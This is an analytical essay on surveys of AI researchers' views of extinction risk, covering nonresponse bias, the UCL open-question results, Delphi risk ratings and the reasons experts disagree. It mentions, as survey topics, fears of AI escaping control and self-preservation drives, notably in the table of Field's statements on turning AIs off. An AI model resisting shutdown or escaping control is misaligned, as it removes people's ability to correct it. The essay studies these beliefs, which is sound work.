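### The organisers and their list of invitees

AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. Both support effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and now treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Grace acknowledges that her group has links with people who work on AI safety. Some researchers therefore suspect that the survey's results are biased towards its funders' views.

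Grace answers that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. Much of the money goes to the respondents, who receive about $50 each. She says it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then put the bias back in. She also told Scientific American that she has written one of the best pieces on the arguments against the idea that AI will drive humanity extinct.

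This is convincing about the numbers but less convincing about the choice of subject. Journals have published the 2016 and 2023 surveys after peer review, and AI Impacts has released a reanalysis of the 2023 data with its code, so a critic who suspects bias can check for it. But even if every figure is unbiased, funders who care about extinction pay for surveys about extinction, and the results get headlines that a survey about discrimination might not.

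Margaret Mitchell, one of the four researchers who answered the pause letter through DAIR, criticizes the list of venues for omitting FAccT and AIES, the main conferences on AI ethics. She received an invitation in 2023 but ignored it, as she usually does when strangers email asking her to do more work. She suspects that the people who reply are more junior or more eager to be heard.

Her point about the venues means that the results describe people who published at six technical venues, not everyone who studies AI. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks that researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented too, because those companies publish less than they used to. In interviews that Palisade Research, a non-profit, released in September 2026, one Google DeepMind researcher gave a probability of at least 10% and a former one about 50%. These interviews can't fill the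 gap because, as SMARTmania explains, Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and members of safety teams are overrepresented.

The bias may also run the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that expert surveys may attract too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. But these researchers aren't necessarily optimistic about safety, and someone who expects powerful machines soon may be more afraid of them.

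### Should anyone ask for guesses?

Dietterich doubts that most respondents analyze the risks carefully, and AI Impacts does not ask them to justify their answers. He would rather fund research on each risk and benefit. Other critics say that even experts have no valid technical basis for predictions about AI.

Grace agrees that the forecasts are probably not very reliable, and that the answers differ so much that most respondents must be far from correct. She gives two reasons for asking anyway. First, people used to say that nobody who works on AI worries about existential risk. That would have been a good reason for the public to relax, but the surveys show that it is false. Second, any policy on AI rests on guesses about the future, and it is better to hear those of many well-informed people than to rely on the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge.

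Her first reason is stronger because it doesn't require the respondents to be right. To test the claim that few researchers share the concern, they only need to report their beliefs honestly. Her second reason also requires their guesses to be better than the alternatives, which a survey of opinion can't establish.

### The researchers who did not answer

Nine out of ten people invited to take the survey in 2024 did not respond, and their opinions could in principle be anything. This is the most serious objection to using the survey to estimate what share of the field is worried.

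Take the share of researchers who would give at least 10%. If 10% of them responded, and 51% of the respondents gave at least 10%, the share among everyone invited is

0.10 × 51% + 0.90 × *q*,

where *q* is the share among those who did not respond. If none of them would have given at least 10%, *q* is zero and the total is about 5%. If all of them would have, the total is about 95%. Without further assumptions, the survey can't narrow the range any more than that.

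AI Impacts removed 23% of the respondents because they had been invited by mistake. If the same proportion of those who didn't respond were also invited by mistake, the response rate among the intended researchers is still about 10%.

Nonresponse is an even bigger problem for critics who prefer the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues. It had 53% more respondents than AI Impacts' 2023 survey, but only 4% of the people contacted responded. Because the views of the other 96% are unknown, the share of all those contacted whose main concern is existential risk could be anywhere from 0.1% to 96%.

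The extremes are not believable in either case, because they require all nonrespondents to have the same opinion. A more useful question is how much more likely worried researchers would have to be than others to respond. In this table, "worried" researchers are those who would give a probability of at least 10%, and every row reproduces the 2024 result, a 10% response rate with 51% of respondents worried.

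| Worried researchers respond | Response rate, worried | Response rate, others | Worried share of all invited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as often as others | 7.5% | 15% | 68% |
| Equally often | 10% | 10% | 51% |
| Twice as often | 15% | 7.5% | 34% |
| Three times as often | 20% | 6.6% | 26% |
| Five times as often | 30% | 5.9% | 17% |
| Ten times as often | 54% | 5.4% | 9% |

So if fewer than a quarter of researchers are worried, the worried ones must be more than three times as likely to respond as the others. Most of the evidence on whether that is plausible comes from the 2023 survey.

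Most people invited to take the survey didn't know that it was about extinction. The invitation gave the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Recipients could look at three pages before they had to answer anything, and only the third mentioned extinction. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, and 95% of those who answered at least one reached the end. The 2016 survey did worse at keeping respondents. *AI hopes and fears in numbers* (Grace, 2017) reported that only three quarters of the people who agreed to take it reached the question about extreme outcomes.

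Grace also works out a worst case for the 2023 survey. If the 5% who dropped out were the least worried of all, and the 5% who skipped the later extinction question were the least worried of the rest, the true median would be the answer now at about the 45th percentile, which is still a 5% chance.

Some recipients may have recognised AI Impacts and guessed the subject. In 2022 Grace sent invitations under different combinations of names and logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and found no systematic difference in who replied. She admits this was not a careful experiment, because she was also changing other things to get more responses.

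The best evidence comes from respondents with little interest in the subject, who are unlikely to have filled in a fifteen-minute questionnaire to raise the alarm. AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Those who answered "a little" or "very little", meaning that the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most, gave a median probability of extinction or disempowerment of 5%, the same as everyone else.

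At the other end, 10.3% said that the subject was a particular interest of theirs, and this group presumably includes the people who work on AI safety. If everyone in the group gave a probability of at least 10%, removing them all would lower the share of respondents who did so from between 37.8% and 51.4%, depending on the question, to between 31% and 46%. That is a noticeable drop, but it leaves many worried people who have no particular interest in the subject.

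Interest in the danger did decide who took part when Kestin and Soares polled their audience at Harvard. Before the talk, the audience's mean probability was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the researchers in 2023. Kestin and Soares attribute the difference partly to self-selection, but also to changes in the question and to more than two years of progress in AI.

AI Impacts also compared respondents with non-respondents on characteristics it could look up. In the journal version of the 2023 results, Grace and her co-authors report that most groups responded at similar rates. Women, however, responded only about 66% as often as researchers in general, and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. Because women made up only about a tenth of the people invited, correcting for their lower response rate could change any percentage by at most 3.4 points. People who had taken their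 first degree in Asia responded 84% as often as average and gave higher probabilities of catastrophe, so correcting for their lower response rate would make the field look more worried.

These comparisons can't detect people who decline to take part because of their opinions. Dietterich is one, and there must be others. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined a link where they could explain why. Only twelve did, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as long-term risks drawing attention away from present problems. Grace thinks such motives might account for about 10% of non-respondents, though she doubts it is that many. If 10% did decline for such reasons and would all have given a probability below 10%, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the worried share would fall from 51% to 46%.

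These checks make it hard to believe that worried researchers are three times as likely to respond as the others. They could well be one and a half times as likely, or even twice, without our being able to tell clearly from the data. A reasonable estimate is that between a third and a little over half of the researchers AI Impacts invited would give at least 10%. This estimate calls for caution mainly because most of the checks come from an earlier survey with a response rate of 15%, and the rate has since fallen to 10%.

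AI Impacts could reduce the uncertainty by offering a random group of researchers much more than $50 to respond, an idea Grace raises. If far more of them responded and their answers were about the same, we could stop worrying about the majority who didn't respond to the survey. If their answers were much lower, the critics would be right that the headline figures are too high.

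## What worries AI researchers most, and what do they want done?

In its questions about extinction, AI Impacts asks only for probabilities, so the answers can't show whether researchers worry more about something else. In the summer of 2024 a team at University College London (UCL) asked thousands of researchers what one thing worried them most about AI, and let them answer in their own words. About 3% wrote about existential risk. The team presented this as a corrective to the attention that extinction gets in public debate.

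### The University College London survey

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues had no ready-made list of AI researchers, so they built one from arXiv, a website where scientists post papers, often before journal review. They collected 43,325 papers from January 2020 to February 2024 in four categories: artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, and computation and language. From the papers' 165,226 authors, the team picked 99,516 at random, invited them by email and sent two reminders, but offered no payment. The survey was open from 20 June to 22 July 2024.

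This is a much broader group than the one AI Impacts invites. It includes scientists in other fields who use AI as a tool and social scientists who study its effects. Three quarters of respondents said their job mostly involved AI. About 77% worked in universities or research organisations, 71% had a PhD and 81% were men. They worked in 92 countries, though the questionnaire was only in English. A quarter were in the United States, 11% in Britain and 8% in China.

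O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. The share whose answers they analysed is much smaller.

| Stage | People | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 99,516 | 100% |
| Started | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Completed | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Analysed | 4,260 | 4.3% |
| Answered the open question | 3,718 | 3.7% |

The team acknowledges that people who answer such surveys are unlikely to be typical of the field. This could bias the results in either direction. The survey was part of a British research project on public voices in AI, according to the record of the first report of the results, UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025). If that subject attracted people who care about AI's social effects, they may have been more likely than others to name social harms.

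UK Research and Innovation funded the work with public money, so critics' suspicion of AI Impacts' funders doesn't apply here. But the UCL team had a point of view too. In their paper, they criticise the field of AI safety for putting speculative risks ahead of immediate ones, and say the framing of AI Impacts' 2023 survey undermines the value of its findings.

The team first tried sorting the 3,718 written answers with software that groups texts by topic, but this didn't help. One researcher then sorted a tenth of the answers by hand into 65 categories. After discussion, the team settled on 51 categories and sorted all the answers, giving each up to three. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam), the team member who did most of the sorting says that subjective judgement shaped the categories, but that people who knew the debates could notice distinctions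 that software would miss.

The table shows the eight most common categories, followed by five that have something to do with existential risk.

| What the answer was about | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| General effects on society | 5.2% |
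| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety, unspecified | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

Existential risk came sixteenth, with roughly 126 answers, but even the largest category had only about one answer in ten. Privacy (4.0%) and inequality (3.8%), which are among the best-known present harms, were named only slightly more often than existential risk, and environmental damage made up 1.3% of answers.

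### How many answers were about losing control?

The 3% figure depends on how finely the team divided the subject. Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. An answer saying that nobody knows how to align a superintelligent machine could fit under alignment, advanced AI or existential risk. The last five categories in the table add up to 12.0%.

That is an upper bound, because one answer could count in several categories. The shares in the full list add up to about 137%, so the average answer fell into about 1.4 categories. The lower bound is 4.0% of respondents, which would be the true figure if the five categories overlapped completely.

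Even 12% is a generous estimate, since many of these answers may not have been about catastrophe. The team's example for alignment and control is a worry about making high-stakes decisions with AI that may not serve our interests, which could apply to a bank's lending software. Their example for advanced AI is a remark that AGI is "the most interesting one", which barely expresses a worry. If these five categories are merged, related categories on other subjects should be merged too. Malicious use and misuse together come to up to 20.5%, so human use of AI remains the larger concern.

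But the categories can also hide fears of catastrophe, because they mostly sort worries by cause, not severity. A researcher who feared that terrorists would use AI to make a virus that kills nearly everyone would have been counted under malicious use, along with someone worried about fake invoices. Karanam notes that few of the people who mentioned misuse said what kind they had in mind.

Some people in the industry do have the virus in mind. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that its journalists ask nearly every AI leader they meet which risk worries them most, and that almost all privately name a pathogen that spreads too quickly and quietly to stop. Axios calls this plausible rather than likely. These are executives and leading engineers, not a sample of researchers, but their answer shows that a risk can be both misuse and a catastrophe. So the share who worried most about an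 AI catastrophe of any kind could exceed 12%, which is an upper limit only on the share who worried most about AI escaping control.

Respondents' answers varied with their beliefs about AGI. About half (51%) agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed, though the survey did not define the term or give a date. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment (5% versus 1%) and less likely to name hype (2% versus 10%).

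### Why a 10% risk can come second

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 51% of respondents to AI Impacts' 2024 survey, conducted five months after the UCL survey closed, gave extinction or permanent disempowerment at least a 10% chance. If both surveys were representative of the same population, no more than one in fifteen of the researchers who gave at least 10% would have named existential risk as their main worry, or no more than about one in four if all the related categories are counted.

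A researcher could easily answer both surveys this way without contradicting herself. Elena, a hypothetical computer vision researcher at a university, thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will one day cause extinction or something as bad. She attributes six of those percentage points to people using AI to make a pathogen or set up a permanent dictatorship, and four to machines that escape control. She is also practically certain that next year criminals will use the kind of image generators her laboratory helps to improve for blackmail.

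AI Impacts asks Elena for a probability, and her answer of 10% puts her among the 51%. When UCL asks what worries her most, she writes "what bad people will do with it", so she is also one of the 10.6% who named malicious use. Both answers are honest. Malicious use is a near-term worry, almost certain to happen and partly her own responsibility, and it also accounts for more than half of the catastrophe she has in mind.

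People rarely worry in proportion to expected deaths, so Elena may believe there is a 10% chance that everyone will die and still worry most about blackmail. A sceptic might doubt that she really believes it, since that chance amounts to an expected loss of 800 million lives. Some respondents probably do give numbers they don't take seriously. But someone who lives on a geological fault may accept a 10% chance of a devastating earthquake and still worry most about the rent. That doesn't mean that she doubts the seismologists, or that her city needs no building code.

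The Cybernews poll of October 2026 provides some direct evidence because it put both kinds of question to the same 103 researchers. More than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* Playtech reports that when they chose the greatest risk of the next ten years, 37.9% picked misuse by people, 28.2% picked structural effects such as concentrated power and economic disruption, and 20.4% picked misaligned AI. Even if everyone who picked misaligned AI was among those who gave catastrophe at least a 10% chance, about a fifth of the sample gave it that chance and picked a different risk. This is partly because one question covers a century and the other a decade. The sample is small, but that fifth answered as Elena would.

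### What the 3% can be used to argue

The UCL result refutes the claim that extinction is the main concern of AI researchers in general, since more respondents named hype than existential risk. It also gives some support to O'Donovan and colleagues' complaint that a few powerful voices make the field look more preoccupied with extreme outcomes than it is.

The answers to the open question do not show that researchers are unconcerned about extinction, although the full title of Karanam's article answers its own question with "Our survey suggests not". The question asked only for their greatest worry. When the same survey let respondents tick any number of possible harms from a list, 77% ticked misinformation and 65% ticked the use of personal data without consent, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*. In the open question, misinformation had 8.8%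 of the answers and privacy 4.0%. So a harm can be the greatest worry of few researchers even when most think it could hurt people.

Karanam is more careful in the body of the article. She says the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because more people wrote about control or alignment and the share was about the same in universities and companies. She thinks the language of existential risk has spread well beyond the Silicon Valley circles it came from, which is surprising given the article's title.

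O'Donovan and colleagues also conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology", as Narayanan and Kapoor do. Most of the worries in the survey's table fit that view, because they concern what people will do with AI. The belief that AGI is inevitable, which 51% hold, fits it less well. Someone could believe both that AGI is inevitable and that it will spread as slowly as electricity did, but we can't tell from the survey how many respondents do.

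The UCL team advises policymakers to work on risks that already concern the public "rather than speculating on future potential risks". That may be good advice, but the survey can't justify it. Ranking problems by how many researchers name them first would give extinction more than twice the priority of AI's damage to the environment, which the team presumably doesn't want.

### Three surveys that measure something else

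Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard published a survey of 2,352 AI scientists in 2025, with a response rate of 8%. They used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers, and compared the scientists with members of the public. O’Donovan and colleagues summarise the results:

| Group | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
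| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The largest group of scientists therefore expects AI to be both very risky and very beneficial. This helps explain why surveys of the same field can produce alarming answers in one case and cheerful ones in another. In the UCL survey, for example, 54% said that AI's benefits outweigh its risks, 33% that the two are about equal and only 9% that the risks are greater. Someone who expects large benefits can say they outweigh the risks and still think the risks are serious. However, we can't tell from these groups how many of the ambivalent scientists were thinking of extinction.

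The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, compared the public with 1,013 people it described as AI experts. O'Donovan and colleagues report that the experts were more optimistic about AI than the public, but that both groups wanted more regulation. Pew asked about AI's effects on society and who should govern it, so its results are more useful for understanding views on regulation than views on catastrophe.

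The third survey does include questions about catastrophe, but it uses the word for much smaller events. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method. In each of three rounds, the experts anonymously rated 24 risks and gave their reasons, then saw what the others had written and could change their ratings. This is meant to remove disagreements caused only by misunderstanding and to stop participants from deferring to the most senior person.

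For each risk, the experts spread their probability over five levels of harm from 2025 to 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democracy. If organisations and governments carried on as they were, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level. They gave AI with dangerous capabilities the highest chance, 21.5%, with a margin of error of about five points. They gave competitive dynamics, the study's term for a race between developers or countries, a 16.6% chance.

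A catastrophe on this scale would be far from extinction. A million deaths would be horrifying, but would leave about 7,999 of every 8,000 people alive, and a single very destructive hurricane can cause $100 billion of damage. With practical safety measures in place, five risks still had more than a 10% chance of being catastrophic. Two of them were environmental harm and inequality with unemployment, either of which could easily cost $100 billion without killing anyone.

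The 21.5% for dangerous capabilities is not comparable with AI Impacts' 18.3%, the average probability that researchers gave in 2024 for extinction or permanent disempowerment. The 21.5% covers five years and includes a large financial loss, while the 18.3% has no time limit. The figures are close enough that a politician could easily mistake them for two estimates of the same danger.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent (a permanent authoritarian regime might be comparable to 100 million deaths rather than one million) and that the experts may have imagined different routes to the same level of harm. They treat the percentages as a summary of beliefs, not as measured frequencies. They say the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which paid for the study and reviewed its design, had no influence on the results. Many of the experts are also co-authors, but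 the core team collected their ratings anonymously and did the analysis.

The study is most useful for comparing risks, since the experts judged all 24 on the same scale. By average severity, the top five were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power, and false information. Misinformation and deliberate misuse were also near the top of the UCL list. Concentration of power made up only 3.9% of the UCL answers, perhaps because people think of the worst case when asked about severity, but of whatever they last read about when asked what worries them.

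### Regulation

Two thirds of the UCL respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' real-world effects. The team had expected less agreement, because researchers in other fields have often passed responsibility on to users. Almost all respondents also thought it important that regulators consider how AI affects different groups of people.

Karanam observes that researchers' focus on how people use AI matches a demand from technology optimists, who want governments to regulate use and leave development alone. The other answers suggest that most researchers wouldn't go that far, because they favour rules on training data, which would regulate development for reasons unrelated to extinction. Only a quarter thought that companies should be free to train models on any publicly available text or images, while more than 65% wanted the original creators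 to have some control, through either a right to opt out or a requirement for permission. Among academics, 47% wanted explicit permission, as did 43% of researchers in industry.

Most respondents also wanted advanced models to be open source, although the survey did not define the term. A majority thought that the technology industry had too much influence over research priorities. Open release is hard to reconcile with misuse, the most common worry in the same survey, because a developer cannot cut off a malicious user once it has published a model. Respondents may have decided that leaving a few companies in control would be worse, or those who feared misuse may not be those who favoured openness. In either case, a government that restricted the release of powerful models to prevent catastrophe would probably face opposition from many researchers.

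Only about 4.0% of the answers to the open question named regulation itself as the main worry. This category combines people who feared too little regulation with people who feared too much or the wrong kind, so it can't be counted for either side. One respondent feared badly planned policies resulting from "hype and misconceptions", which is close to the distortion argument.

The experts in the Delphi study thought that developers of general-purpose AI, governments, regulators and standards bodies were mainly responsible for reducing risks. They considered users and the general public the most vulnerable. Peter Slattery, a member of the core team, told MIT Sloan that competition gives laboratories and governments little incentive to slow down or invest enough in safety, so laws and treaties may become necessary. This is his own inference, and the experts' ratings of responsibility do not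 amount to support for a treaty.

### Safety research and the pace of development

Researchers disagree least about the call for more safety research. Respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks should have a higher priority, Gizmodo reported, but they were split over whether AI progress should speed up or slow down. Respondents to the AAAI survey showed similar agreement about goals, with 77% putting AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of the direct pursuit of AGI.

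In the UCL survey, four in ten respondents disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% agreed. Disagreeing doesn't necessarily mean wanting a slowdown, because someone content with the present pace would also disagree. Respondents who thought AGI inevitable were more likely than others to want the fastest development, even though they were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry. The ones who wanted speed may not be the ones who named those worries, but evidently not everyone who takes AGI seriously wants to slow it down.

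On 7 November 2026, Digital Journal reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). This is almost certainly the Cybernews survey of 1 to 9 October, whose figures match. In that survey, 39.2% of the researchers wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems and 15.7% wanted to suspend it, a total of 54.9%. Another 25.5% wanted to keep the present pace.

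The 15.7% chose an option that Playtech and Alliancy both describe as a temporary suspension, so "stopping" is too strong a word for it. About four in ten respondents wanted slower progress and about one in six wanted a pause. The survey gives no figure for a permanent halt.

A survey of 103 people also can't establish that a majority of the field agrees. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from about 45% to 65%. About 44% of the respondents were in Europe, 26% in Asia and 21% in North America, where most of the leading companies are based. Cybernews carried out the survey itself, online, in the weeks after Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Warnings of extinction were constantly in the news then, and some respondents might have answered differently in August.

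The UCL and Cybernews surveys asked different questions, so it would also be wrong to conclude from their figures that support for a slowdown rose from 40% to 55% in two years. The UCL question was about AI in general and offered no option to slow down, while the Cybernews question was only about frontier systems. A researcher who wants faster progress in medical imaging and slower progress at OpenAI could have agreed with the UCL statement and voted for a slowdown in the Cybernews survey.

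Open letters are an even worse guide, because only people who agree with them sign. *Pacing the Frontier*, the letter for a coordinated slowdown that Anthropic's chief executive joined in July 2026, had more than 1,250 signatories, including staff of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* says they "begged" the American government to slow AI down, but the passages it quotes are milder. The signatories say the world "may need the option to buy time" and lacks the technical means and the institutions to slow the whole frontier deliberately. A researcher could support building those means without having decided whether anyone should use them yet.

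## Why do AI researchers disagree about the risk?

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, has put the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe at 99%. Yann LeCun has put it below 1%. Both know the field well, so at least one of them must be badly wrong for some reason other than ignorance of how AI works. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, takes this gap as a starting point. (P(doom) is an informal name for a person's estimate of that probability.)

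Groups of researchers also differ, but by less. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit for leading people in AI safety and existential risk polled the attendees, and 59 agreed to make their answers public. The table compares these 59 with the respondents to AI Impacts' 2024 survey and with three current or former employees of AI companies who spoke out in September 2026.

| Who | Outcome | Deadline | Probability |
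|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment | None | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Summit attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | AI kills all humans | About ten years | Over 10% |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | AI leads to extinction | None given | At least 10% |
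| Geoffrey Irving, formerly OpenAI and DeepMind | Extinction | None given | About 50% |

Hubinger's 10% is a much stronger claim than the median researcher's 10%, because it excludes disempowerment and is limited to a decade. The summit question covered every cause, including nuclear war, so some of the 25% may be unrelated to AI.

The attendees also disagreed with each other. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and about a quarter gave 14% or less, which is below the average for AI researchers in general. They may also have had different disasters in mind. When asked where the field should put more resources, 73% chose the danger that people use AI to seize power, but on balance the attendees leaned slightly towards putting fewer resources into the danger that AI itself takes over.

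One commenter on the results objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them memos arguing for those ideas, and then polled them. An organiser replied that many attendees had thought about the questions long before and had probably answered before reading the memos. Even so, people who think the risk is negligible rarely become leaders in preventing it, so the median measures the level of concern among people who already worry about the risk.

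### Who speaks out

Selection is an even bigger problem with the public statements of September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI, wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out, according to NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*. Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He also said that the risk from present models is low. He is worried about superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves.

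Others soon joined them. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who co-wrote an influential 2016 paper with Anthropic's future chief executive, said he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Nanda and Irving gave their estimates in video interviews with Palisade Research, which has published 12 of the 22 interviews it recorded. According to SMARTmania, only one of those 12 interviewees had worked at Anthropic.

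Suppose the leading companies employ 5,000 researchers, and 250 of them think the chance of extinction is at least 10%. If one in ten of the 250 speaks out and nobody else does, the public hears from 25 worried insiders. It would also hear from 25 if 2,500 researchers were that worried and only one in a hundred spoke out. We can therefore infer very little from the number of warnings about the share of employees who agree with them. Researchers who think the danger is tiny have little reason to say so, and newspapers don't report on engineers staying in their jobs.

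Selection can also hide concern. Coxon says that many executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private. He may well be right about the people he talked to, but people tend to confide in colleagues they expect to sympathise, so he could be overestimating how worried AI developers are in general. An anonymous survey inside the companies, with a high response rate, would be much better evidence.

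The estimates also change when others report them. According to a summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, Anthropic researchers see a chance of over 10% that AI wipes out humanity "this decade". Hubinger had said "within the next decade", as the article reports further down. The summary combines his probability with Coxon's earlier date, which produces a claim neither man made.

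### Which beliefs go together

Field's survey is small, but it covers the beliefs behind researchers' level of concern. Field emailed it to 1,090 people who had published a paper or worked in machine learning for at least a year. Most had published at the NeurIPS conference. The others included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of Field's LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the work. About 10% (111 people) responded.

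Field used a language model to extract the main objections to worrying about AI from 42 interviews that another researcher, Vael Gates, had conducted with AI experts. Field turned the most common objections into nine survey statements, which respondents rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

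| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers (mean) | Academics (mean) | Industry (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs, now or later, may have welfare we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
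| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

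Since 43% thought catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them, at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. These views are compatible. An engineer can think newspapers exaggerate the danger of bridges collapsing and still expect bridge designers to worry about it. Politicians who hear either figure may therefore imagine two hostile camps, when many researchers hold both views.

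The figures for safety researchers come from very few people. Field reports that they made up 9.3% of respondents, or about ten people if everyone stated an occupation. But all nine of their average ratings are multiples of one-seventh, rounded to two decimal places, so almost certainly only seven of them rated the statements. Most came from a single fellowship. The same check suggests that 14 people from industry and 55 academics rated the statements.

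Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People who saw future AI as a controllable tool tended to think that it would have no goals of its own, that we could turn it off and that the risks were overstated. They also wanted AGI sooner. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected drives such as self-preservation to emerge and thought researchers should be concerned.

The clusters are groups of correlated beliefs, though, and not necessarily groups of people. Height and shoe size are correlated, but people don't fall into two distinct groups, because most are near the middle on both. The academics' averages are close to 3 on most of the statements about AI's nature and risks, which could mean that they are split between two worldviews or that many of them are unsure.

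The names of the clusters are also misleading about where the groups differ most. Safety researchers were only slightly more likely than the others to expect self-preservation drives (3.71 versus about 3.35), but they were much less likely to think that we can always switch a badly behaved system off (1.29 versus 2.93 among academics). These results come from only seven safety researchers, but they suggest that this group stands out more for doubting that people could stop an AI with drives of its own than for expecting such an AI.

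### Unfamiliarity with the arguments

Field suspects that some researchers are sceptical because they haven't read the research on AI safety. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Of the researchers surveyed, 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name, and 21% knew at least a fair amount about it. "Scalable oversight" refers to methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents who knew it well, 15% thought that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

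Respondents who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were slightly less inclined to believe that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. The seven safety researchers may account for most of the correlation, since they know the term and are very worried. If they averaged 3.5 on the familiarity scale, which runs from 0 to 4, and everyone else averaged about 1.1, that gap alone would produce a correlation of roughly −0.2, even if familiarity made no difference among the other respondents. Those averages are assumptions, but Field could check the explanation by recalculating the correlation without the safety researchers.

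Cause and effect could also run the other way. People who think that AI could kill everyone have more reason to study how than people who find the idea absurd, just as people who believe in astrology know more of its vocabulary than people who don't. The safety researchers in Field's study were also less familiar than others with some technical concepts in machine learning. By the same reasoning, a sceptic could conclude that worry comes from knowing too little about how the systems work.

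Field ran an experiment that could help separate the two directions. Each respondent read a short passage chosen at random and then rated the statements again. Three passages warned about dangerous technology, one each by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a Wired article about the misuse of AI that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly, but the rise could have been due to chance, and respondents reacted similarly whichever passage they read.

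If researchers were sceptical only because they had never come across the arguments, we would expect a clear statement of them to have more effect. But the readings took less than five minutes, and only 87 people continued past them, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could detect only a large change. An hour with a persuasive speaker shifted views considerably more in the Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed, though most of that audience was already worried.

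AI Impacts' 2023 survey provides better evidence against the explanation that sceptics are unfamiliar with the subject, because the respondents who had thought least about it were typically as worried as the rest. Unfamiliarity may explain some individuals' scepticism, but it can't explain much of the disagreement across the field.

### Different expectations

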